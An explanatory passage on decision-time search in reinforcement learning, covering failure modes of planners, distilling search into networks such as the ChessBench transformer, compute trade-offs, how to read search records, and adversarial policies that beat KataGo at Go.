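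Search can also take the form of extra training. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) describes a system that copies its policy and value networks at each decision, trains the copies on imagined experience starting from the current situation, and takes an action from the updated policy. The training is ordinary reinforcement learning but, like a search, it starts afresh for each decision, with new copies of the stored networks.

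### When search misses the good plan

A search can fail with a perfect world model simply because there are too many futures. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a chain of situations. At each step one of A actions leads forward, and every other action leads to a dead end worth nothing. If a planner samples m random sequences of n actions, the chance that at least one of them avoids the dead end is:

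1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance that at least one sample contains the right sequence is 0.63 for three steps and one in ten million for ten steps, even with perfect predictions. With a good policy that gave the right action a probability of 0.9 at each step, a single ten-step sample would succeed 35% of the time. A policy that gave the right action a probability of only 0.01 would do worse than random sampling.

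How a planner samples actions also affects how often it fails. Yin and colleagues tested three published world models on three tasks, keeping each model, its goal measure and the number of imagined attempts fixed. The models read actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, neighbouring actions were usually similar, so a block produced a steady movement. The standard planner sampled all five actions independently, and they tended to cancel out. When Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and repeated it five times, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. At least 55% of the original failures (38%, allowing for chance) were therefore avoidable without improving the world model.

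Hidden information causes a different problem. Suppose the vehicle at the junction can't see which of the two left-hand exits has the 5 and which has the 0. A simple search might guess the layout at the start of each simulation and choose the best exit for that layout. It would find the 5 every time, so it would value the left turn at 5. The real vehicle has to pick an exit blindly, so turning left is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 on the right. Poker has the same problem, with the added difficulty that a bet can reveal something about a player's cards. Search programs have beaten top poker players, but they need methods designed for hidden information. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address such games.

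Chance can cause the opposite mistake. If a coin toss decides which exit has the 5, and the vehicle sees the result before it has to choose, turning left is worth 5. But MuZero's dynamics function predicts only one next state for each action, so it can't represent both results of the toss. A search that follows such a model to the exits finds an average of 2.5 at each and turns right. If the probabilities are known, a planner can add a branch for each result, which makes the tree wider. DeepMind researchers later extended MuZero to chance events, in work that *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites.

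### When search exploits errors

A search picks the plan with the best estimate, but a plan may come out best only because its estimate is too high. The more plans the search compares, the larger this error tends to be. Suppose many plans are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. A learned model's errors also tend to be larger in situations unlike its training data, which a search over all possible actions can easily reach.

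Yin and colleagues saw this happen in Push-T. They tried their block sampling with another planner, which carries out a single sampled plan, whereas the cross-entropy method averages the best ones. With this planner, 35.4% of the planned five-action movements went outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% with the cross-entropy method. Block sampling had reduced failures with the cross-entropy method, but it lowered this planner's success rate.

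Some researchers limit where the search can go. *CLAW* (2026) replaces each sampled action with the nearest one from a reference set produced from data. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) penalizes any plan whose predicted states the model reconstructs badly, a sign that those states are unfamiliar. Both methods also stop the planner from finding good but unusual plans.

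### Adding search to a policy that worked without it

Chang and colleagues tested whether an accurate model is enough to make search useful, using two systems with similar networks. TD-MPC2 normally chooses its actions by search. MR.Q uses only its policy to act, and learns to predict what follows its actions only to improve its internal features. They added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then compared scores on 17 tasks with simulated bodies.

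Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16. The accuracy of the models doesn't explain the difference. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q's predictions of total future reward were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score on that task by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, on a scale that ends at 1,000.

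The team traced the damage to the value estimates. Both systems train the value network as if the policy network will choose the next action. When search chooses instead, the system seldom tries the actions its policy would have chosen, so if the value network overrates one of them, experience doesn't correct the error. The error then inflates the estimates for earlier situations, which the search uses to score its plans. With search added, MR.Q overestimated its future rewards on nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest on the one task where search helped. This is a correlation, but the team also tested a remedy.

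The modified system, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, so a plan scores well only if all ten rate it highly. These are the average scores for each of the four task groups, which together contain more than 50 tasks. Gym scores use different units from the rest, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Tasks | MR.Q, policy alone | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
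|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q includes a few other changes, but the ten networks seem to matter most. With only two networks, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym, by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, and by just 0.04 on the Control Suite, where the policy alone still did slightly better than the repaired search.

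In these experiments, search also gathered the data from which the networks learned, so the damage to MR.Q built up during training. The results don't show that search would harm a finished policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues provide some evidence on that question, because they varied the length of MuZero's search after training. In Go, the moves kept improving even when searches were a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations and longer searches did slightly worse, presumably because the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

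## What a decision costs, and how search is turned into a policy

The cross-entropy planner for Push-T simulates 9,000 attempts before it moves the block. Its world model processes actions in groups of five, so a 25-action attempt takes five predictions and a whole plan takes 45,000. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a network that makes a plan with 20 predictions.

LePlanner begins with a rough plan. The world model predicts where the plan leads, and the network corrects the plan using the predicted states and their distances from the goal. It makes three corrections, so the world model makes five predictions for each of four versions of the plan. In Amos's terms the method is semi-amortised, because the network learned in training how to improve a plan but still uses the world model's predictions for every decision.

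LePlanner makes 2,250 times fewer predictions than the cross-entropy method but runs only 3 to 49 times faster, depending on the task and on how often the system replans. One likely reason is that a graphics processor can run the cross-entropy method's 300 candidate plans in each round in parallel. LePlanner also has to run its network between predictions.

The system can replan after each group of five actions or carry out the whole plan first. On Push-T this choice matters a great deal. These are success rates over the same 50 attempts:

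| Planner | Replans after each group | Carries out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, first version | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, final version | 94% | 88% |

The paper's summary gives 98% for Push-T. That figure also comes from replanning after each group, but it is the best result from eleven sets of 50 attempts. The average over the eleven sets was 94.5%, so 94% is the fairer number. Each attempt counts for two percentage points, and Bansal and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from gaps of less than about eight points. LePlanner is therefore clearly more successful than the cross-entropy method when both replan often, and about as successful when both carry out whole plans.

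The first version failed because its training objective rewarded reaching the goal at the end of the plan. Each time the system replanned, that end moved further into the future, so the system kept approaching the goal without arriving. The final version learned to arrive as soon as the recorded example did. The cross-entropy method may have the same problem if it scores plans only by where they end, but a programmer could change the score without retraining anything.

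### Computation that can stop at any point

An *anytime algorithm* has an answer ready whenever it has to stop, and improves that answer if it has more time. LePlanner can't make good use of much more time than it had in training. In one test, its predicted results improved up to the fifth correction and got worse from the sixth on.

Gao and colleagues built AMBI, which retrains copies of its networks before each action, to work this way. If it has no time, it acts from its stored policy. With its full budget, it runs eight rounds, each with 128 imagined sequences of three steps, or 3,072 imagined steps before one real action. In tests on a single trained agent, a simulated humanoid learning to walk, the score rose with the budget, and most of the gain came in fewer than eight rounds. Retraining the policy without also retraining the value network helped very little.

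*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier system of this kind on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The trained policy alone got a perfect score in 63% of games. An existing search that looked one step ahead took 4 seconds per move and raised this to 74%. The new method looked three moves ahead, took 88 seconds per move on more hardware, and reached 75%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance over 2,000 games. In a harder version with fewer hints, the three figures were 17.5%, 25.9% and 27.9%. The new method's advantage was clearer when it searched for both players' moves together, reaching 31%.

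### Training a network on the results of a search

A developer can also run the search during training and store the results in a network. AlphaZero does this with every position it meets in its training games. It runs 800 simulations, and the network then learns to output the share of visits that each move received. The loss is the behaviour-cloning loss again, except that it covers every move in proportion to its visits:

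loss = −Σ over a of (N(s, a) / ΣN) × log π(a|s)

In the earlier three-move example, the policy's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 800 simulations, the visits would be about 149, 635 and 15, so the training target is 19%, 79% and 2%. The network's loss on this position is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.57 if the network reproduced the target exactly. The network's other output is trained to predict who won the game.

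The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a prior near 0.79 for the second move instead of 0.3. It runs fewer simulations on the first move and can go deeper along the better line, which gives the network an even better target.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called this cycle *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The network is the apprentice, and a tree search guided by the network is the expert. The expert finds better moves than the apprentice would have chosen, the apprentice learns to imitate them, and the expert then searches with the improved apprentice. DAgger uses a similar loop, but its expert stays the same.

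Two things limit how fast the apprentice network improves. The search has to play better than the network, or the network has nothing to learn from it. The network must also be able to copy the search closely, or it loses part of the gain in each round. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the two are worth combining because a search can find strong actions in one position but learns nothing that carries over to another, while a network can generalise across positions.

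### ChessBench

AlphaZero's network learns from search so that it can guide more search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tests how well a network can play if it learns from a strong engine and then never searches. The team took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years.

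The largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move as input and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. The mean of this distribution is its value estimate for the move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest estimate, without generating any future positions.

The network could not have achieved this result by memorizing positions, because chess has too many of them. Of the positions in the test games, 14.7% also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%, and the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network got every move right.

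The team also held a tournament and gave each program an *Elo rating*, a number based on its results against the others. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting draws as half, and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

| Program | Searches | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
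| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| ChessBench transformer, 270M | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. Search raised its policy network's rating by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693, so the searching versions would be expected to score about 96% and 98% against their policy networks alone. Even one step of look-ahead helped. When the programs tried each legal move and used their value networks to evaluate the resulting position, Leela reached a rating of 2418 and AlphaZero a rating of 1992.

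The transformer played about as well as Leela's policy network and 412 points below the engine that had labelled its training data. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a network can store a good but not perfect approximation of Stockfish's search, and they did not know whether a larger network would close the gap. They also warned against comparing the rows of different programs too closely, because some programs had access to the history of the game and the programs had learned in different ways. It is safer to compare the two Leela rows with each other, or the two AlphaZero rows, because each pair uses the same network.

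### Why one network has two ratings

The transformer also played on Lichess, where its rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the team used the Lichess rating against programs to set the tournament's scale. The rating against people is in the grandmaster range on that site, and it is the one other papers usually quote.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations but didn't test them. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, which matters because the network is bad at finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move.

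The two numbers may also be on different scales. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so few games connect the two groups' ratings. The network occasionally makes tactical mistakes, and programs may exploit these more reliably than people do.

The rating against people is based on 174 fast games, and the player used some search. To keep it from making aimless moves in won positions, the team had Stockfish check any position in which the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, Stockfish chose the move from those five.

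### Chess without search since 2024

Later networks reached a similar strength with far less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, adapted the transformer to the geometry of the board. Their largest network scored 2347 by playing its policy's top move, using about a thirtieth of the ChessBench transformer's computation per move. It learned from games that an older Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move.

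Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from a related network, rated 2374, that Leela's developers had released. They argue that copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one. First, the shares of visits partly reflect what the search was exploring, so they only roughly indicate which move wins most often. In one endgame where only one move was checkmate, the network gave that move 69% and a harmless check 27%. Second, the training games came from a player that searched, and a weaker player without search gets into different positions, as a behaviour-cloned policy does.

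As a remedy, the network played against itself without search and learned from the results. The best version gained about 17 points of playing strength, with a margin of error of 8, but part of that gain is probably luck because it was picked from many versions. Another version, trained only on puzzles, raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost about 258 points of playing strength. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for games when judging how much of a search a network has absorbed.

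The original network also did worse when checkmate was more moves away, solving 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. A search can spend more time on a harder position, while this network does the same amount of computation for every position.

*CHSM8* (2026) rated a range of recent chess networks by their results against Stockfish. One, ChessLFM, rose from 1687 to 2001 when it searched three moves deep, but its time per move rose from 24 to 759 milliseconds. DeepMind's 270M transformer scored 2505 on this scale without search, so a better-trained network was stronger and over 30 times faster than one that searched. Ratings of this kind depend heavily on the opponents, and the 136M version scored higher still, at 2584, although it had been the weaker of the two in DeepMind's own tournament.

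For the same reason, Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from fast online play. One exception is a match reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela policy network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Nobody has tested such a network in slow tournament games. The ChessBench transformer also seems to depend on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its strength drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

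The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a list with longer games and a different scale. Better networks have made these programs stronger without replacing search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network added more than 100 points to Leela with its search running, enough to win tournaments against Stockfish.

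### When storing a search pays off

Storing a search in a network costs a lot at the start and saves a little on each decision. Leaving aside the cost of training the network, it pays off after this many decisions:

break-even = cost of labelling / (cost of a searched decision − cost of a network decision)

Labelling for ChessBench took 8,864 days, or about 766 million seconds. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move by searching every legal move for 50 milliseconds each. If the network chose moves instantly, it would have to make 766 million / 1.5, or about 510 million, decisions to save as much time as the labelling took. At 40 moves per game, this is nearly 13 million games. The number of decisions is close to the number of positions in the dataset because labelling a position takes as long as choosing one move by search. The network actually takes 57 milliseconds per move,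 which raises the total to about 531 million decisions if a second on any machine counts the same. Including the network's training, which used 128 of Google's AI chips, would raise it further.

This calculation is generous to the network, because the search it replaces plays 412 points better. Leela with 400 simulations takes 116 milliseconds per move and is 559 points stronger than the transformer. Compared with that, the transformer saves only 59 milliseconds per move and would need 13 billion decisions to recover the cost of labelling, while still playing worse. (Someone had to pay for Leela's training too.)

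Monroe and Chalmers's network is a similar case. Its 500 million training games contained about 200 positions each, so Leela used search to make roughly 100 billion decisions in producing them. Training used only about 15 billion samples from these games, so a smaller collection might have been enough.

LePlanner made up for the computation used in its training after far fewer plans. Training took 20,000 steps with 128 examples each, and every example needed 20 predictions, for a total of about 51 million. The cross-entropy method makes that many predictions in about 1,140 plans. Training also has to work backwards through the predictions, which might triple the figure to a few thousand plans. LePlanner needed less computation because nobody ran a full search to label its examples. The world model is itself a network, so training could calculate directly how a change in the plan would change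 the predicted result. The rules of chess don't allow that calculation. LePlanner also had to learn only one simulated task at a time.

When the computation happens matters as well as how much there is. Ten thousand processors could have labelled the ChessBench data in less than a day, long before anyone played a game. A robot that has to react in 50 milliseconds can't use a plan that takes a second to compute, however few decisions it makes. A system that makes a few important decisions and has an hour for each has little reason to avoid searching.

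### Trading training for search

Developers can use somewhat more compute for training to reduce the compute needed for search, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved copies during training, and had them play each other. On the 9×9 board, the copies played with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

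Training with ten times as much computation could reduce the computation needed for each decision by a factor of about 15, with no loss of strength. Training with a hundred times as much could reduce it by a factor of about 225. No further reduction is possible once the search is down to a single position.

The exchange rate between training and search gives another break-even point. Suppose training takes C units of compute and each searched decision takes s. Ten times the training takes an extra 9C and reduces the compute per decision to s/15, so it saves compute overall after about 9.6 × C/s decisions. If the original training took as much compute as a million searched decisions, the break-even point is about 9.6 million decisions.

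The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation at the moment of choice to achieve much more. The paper's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network in every position that might arise. Hex on a 9×9 board is a small game, and the best of these networks played it almost perfectly after about three hours of training on one graphics card, so the rate of 10 to 15 may not apply elsewhere.

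In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew similarly with computation in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. If their law also held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger for the same amount of training computation with networks up to a hundred times larger. But a larger network is slower to run, so a smaller one may be better when time per move is limited. Developers of language models face a similar choice. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) cites the argument that developers who account for the computation needed to run a model should train a smaller one on more data.

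Extra search can also improve a policy's play far more than the same amount of extra training, as Fickinger and colleagues found in the video game Ms. Pacman. They gave a partly trained policy, which scored 1,880, 800,000 more simulated steps. Using the steps for ordinary training raised the score to 1,920. Using them to adjust the policy before its moves, starting each time from the current situation, raised it to 5,510. However, the second method seems to have used all 800,000 steps in a single game. It would need as many again for the next game, whereas a trained policy keeps its improvement in later games.

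Task difficulty also affects the tradeoff between generating more answers and training more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified model in which a system generates several answers and a scoring function picks one. Generating more answers helped more than adding training data when the scoring was accurate and the task fairly easy, but this advantage shrank as the task became harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), which uses another simplified model, found that training can make each further attempt more useful. While that lasts, more of a fixed budget should go to training than a simple comparison of training and further attempts would suggest.

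*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that computation at the moment of choice improves only the current answer, but a system can save it for the hard cases. Training has to take place before anyone knows which cases those will be, so no exchange rate between the two kinds of computation captures this advantage.

### What the network is not taught

A search of 800 simulations builds a tree of up to 800 positions, but AlphaZero's network learns only from the visit shares at the root and the result of the game. In the example, the label of 19%, 79% and 2% omits the opponent's replies, the positions they led to, and when the second move began to look better than the first.

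ChessBench's labels leave out even more of the search. Stockfish examined many positions to produce each label, but the network received only a single estimate of the chance of winning. The network could therefore switch between winning plans, whereas a search that had kept the line to a forced mate could have played the next move in it.

Networks trained on search results play better when the labels keep more of those results. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on 40 million labels each. The first learned only which move Stockfish preferred, the second learned the winning chances for each position, and the third learned the winning chances for individual moves. The second and third ended up about 250 points stronger than the first. A label that names only the preferred move doesn't record whether that move was far better than the alternatives or barely better.

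Winning chances are still only the results of a comparison, but a developer could also put some of the search itself into the training data. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) partly does this by training a chess network to predict future moves as well as the present one. Most distillation leaves the search out, because a network that has to reproduce it step by step saves much less time.

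The same label can also come from different comparisons. An engine might give a move a 40% chance of winning because it loses a pawn by force, and give the same 40% to a move in another position because it leaves the king exposed in a long endgame. Training penalises the network equally for missing 40%, whether it followed the opponent's replies or relied on a pattern that usually goes with bad moves. A network trained this way may still come to compare future moves internally if that helps it predict the labels, but the labels don't require it to.

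## What the record of a search shows

Distilling a search into a policy discards most of the search, but a program that searches at decision time can save its comparisons for someone to read later.

The documentation of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, lists what the record of a search contains for each move tried from the current position: the number of visits, the prior, the estimated chance of winning, the expected lead in points and the *principal variation*, which is the expected line of play. Leela Chess Zero's wiki defines this line as the most-visited move at each level of the tree. KataGo can also print the network's estimate for the current position before any search, and a prediction of which player will end up owning each point on the board.

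In the sample from KataGo's documentation, the search made 500 visits. It gave 495 of them to one move, which had a prior of 0.89, and split four among three others. The board had more than 350 empty points, so the search tried about one legal move in ninety. The expected line of play was eleven moves long.

### What an observer can look up

An observer with a full record of the search can answer some questions exactly. To find out whether the program examined a particular reply, the observer follows the moves leading to it in the search tree and reads its visit count. If the count is zero, the program never evaluated the reply after that sequence of moves.

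The record also shows how the program's rule produced its choice, which is not always the move with the best estimate. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns search statistics into sentences for a collection of over 1,400 games. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program played a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move's estimate was 0.02% higher. The system correctly reported that the program passed over the other move because the search had visited it fewer times.

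At the junction, an observer can easily tell what would have changed the choice. Turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 3, so the choice changes if the value of turning left drops below 3. In Monte Carlo tree search, a different value at one leaf would have sent later simulations elsewhere, so the observer has to run the search again with the change in place rather than edit one number in the record. KataGo makes some of these experiments easy by letting a user forbid chosen moves for either player down to a set depth. A search that runs on several processors at once may give slightly different results each time, so a close decision needs more than one rerun.

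If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the record can contain the whole reason for a value. In another of Kowalski and colleagues' examples, the search proved without estimates that a move won in two turns. But in chess and Go, most lines stop at a network's estimate.

### Why a position scored 0.7

When a network gives a position a value of 0.7, the record contains the 0.7 but not the calculation behind it. Chess programs used to be easier to interpret. Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula that had separate terms for features such as threats to pieces. An observer could print the terms and see which ones had raised the score. Version 12 then made a small neural network the main evaluator, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts.

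In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to read human chess concepts, including the terms of an older Stockfish formula, from the activations of AlphaZero's network at each depth and at many stages of training. AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up these concepts from human games.

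The probes recovered many concepts, often more accurately from the activations than from the network's input, which suggests that the network was computing something related to those concepts. The reconstructions were incomplete. The team also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts alone. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning the number and value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

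McGrath and colleagues point out that these probes, like others, show only correlation, so they can't establish that an exposed king raised a position's score to 0.7.

A later paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people had not already named. It kept those that another AI agent could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied them through puzzles, with part of AlphaZero's search tree as the explanation. The method looked for a single linear concept behind each plan, so it could miss plans that combine several. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines the mechanism in more detail by breaking a Leela network's computation into smaller parts. An observer who asks about a particular output, such as 0.7, still can't get an itemised answer like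 those the old Stockfish formula provided.

### Moves that the search never tried

The prior can keep a move out of the search. A program has to assume a value for a move it hasn't visited. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero treats such a move as a draw. Leela takes the value of the current position and subtracts an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried, because the remaining moves are probably worse.

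Under the selection rule, a move with a low prior can go unvisited for a long time. Suppose one move has a prior of 0.9 and has received every visit so far, an unvisited move is valued at 0.2 less than that move, and the constant c is 1.5 as before. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 330 visits to the favourite. With a prior of 0.001, the first visit comes after about 20,000, and with a prior of 0.0001, after about 1.8 million.

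The prior excludes far more moves deeper in the tree, because each position gets only a share of the visits. Under the same assumptions, the search does not try any reply with a prior below about 0.022 at a position with 100 visits. If the opponent's best reply is one of these, the search will overrate the line that leads to that position.

The record shows that the search skipped the reply, which has a low prior and no visits. But it contains no evidence that the reply was bad, and it doesn't explain the low prior, which comes from the policy network. An observer who wants to test a particular reply can play it on the board and have the program search from there.

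### Positions that may not exist

Each node in AlphaZero's search tree is a board position, while each node in MuZero's is a list of numbers that need not describe any real situation.

The theory behind this design is *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies if it gives the right values for all of them, even if it gets other things wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as more policies and value functions are included, until only the true model is left. A model that has to be right about only a few policies can therefore be quite wrong about what would happen next.

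He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero meets even this looser standard. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then took sequences of actions and compared the rewards that the model predicted with the rewards that the real environment gave:

error = |total real reward − total predicted reward|

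Both totals give less weight to later rewards. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even for actions the agent would usually take. It was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

When an agent does not take an unusual action, the record of its search may show a low value for that action. But the agent's model is least accurate for unusual actions, so the value may be wrong. An observer with access to the real environment or an exact simulator can check by carrying out the actions there.

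He and colleagues also found that the learned prior reduces the effect of errors in MuZero's model by keeping the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole-balancing task it worked to some extent, but much less well than a search with the exact simulator. These are small tasks, and MuZero's model seems more useful in Go, where its moves kept improving with much longer searches.

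### When the best score explains little

People naturally explain a planner's choice by saying that the chosen plan had the best score. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured how useful this explanation is for two published world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which plan with the cross-entropy method. Each model turns images into lists of numbers. It scores a plan by the distance between the list it predicts for the end of the plan and the list for a picture of the goal.

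The tasks were simulated, so Zhang and Li could return to the start of an episode and carry out every plan from the last round of the search. They compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 plans) with the published setting (30 rounds of 300). In PointMaze the system moves a ball through a maze, and in Wall it has to get through a door into another room. These are the results for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task.

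| Task | Search | At least one plan works | Best-scored plan works | Random plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | Large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T | Small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | Large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | Small | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | Large | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

After the small search in PointMaze, the last round nearly always contained a plan that worked, but the plan with the best score often failed. After the large search, a plan drawn at random from the last round did about as well as the one with the best score. The score was still useful during the search because it determined which plans shaped each new round. By the last round, this selection had already removed most of the flaws that the score could reveal.

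So a record of the final comparison explains little about why the plan worked. The planner carries out the average of the ten best-scored plans rather than the single best one, and it never scores that average.

When the system replanned after every five steps, it succeeded in about 90% of PointMaze episodes with either search, so the success rate doesn't reveal any of this. Zhang and Li located the fault by scoring the image that each plan actually led to instead of the predicted one. They measured error on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random. In PointMaze, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of it came from the model's predictions. In Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the distance itself was a poor measure of which plan was best.

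The study covers only two models. In a fourth task, with a robot arm, none of the final plans worked, and the score did no better than chance among them.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

A search can also be deep and fully recorded but wrong throughout. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. This program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

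The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones and then surrounding the ring KataGo has made. KataGo does not try to save the ring until it is too late. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

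| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Each of the last two figures comes from 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page about the project, notes that the program can still rate a win as very likely many moves after the game can no longer be saved.

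Averaging over many leaves cancels out a network's errors only if the network overrates some leaves and underrates others. Here the same network scored every leaf and probably overrated the ring in nearly all of them. A human player who looked at KataGo's map of predicted ownership might notice that the map showed a doomed group as safe. Someone who trusted the program's judgement would find thousands of lines whose evaluations all seemed to agree.

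Wang and colleagues found signs of the problem inside the network by comparing positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. A few channels in layer 26 reacted strongly to the difference, while earlier layers showed no comparable reaction.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated network with 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that a newer attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

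*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The team also tried two other repairs. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which lost 78% of games at the same number of visits. The type of network therefore did not cause the weakness, and the team suspects self-play training instead.

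The defences increased the compute needed for new attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the networks failed to learn the general idea of a surrounded ring, which Tseng and colleagues say people can easily explain to a beginner.

### Summaries of a large tree

A person who read one position per second would need 116 days to get through a search of 10 million visits. In practice people read a summary, usually the principal variation.

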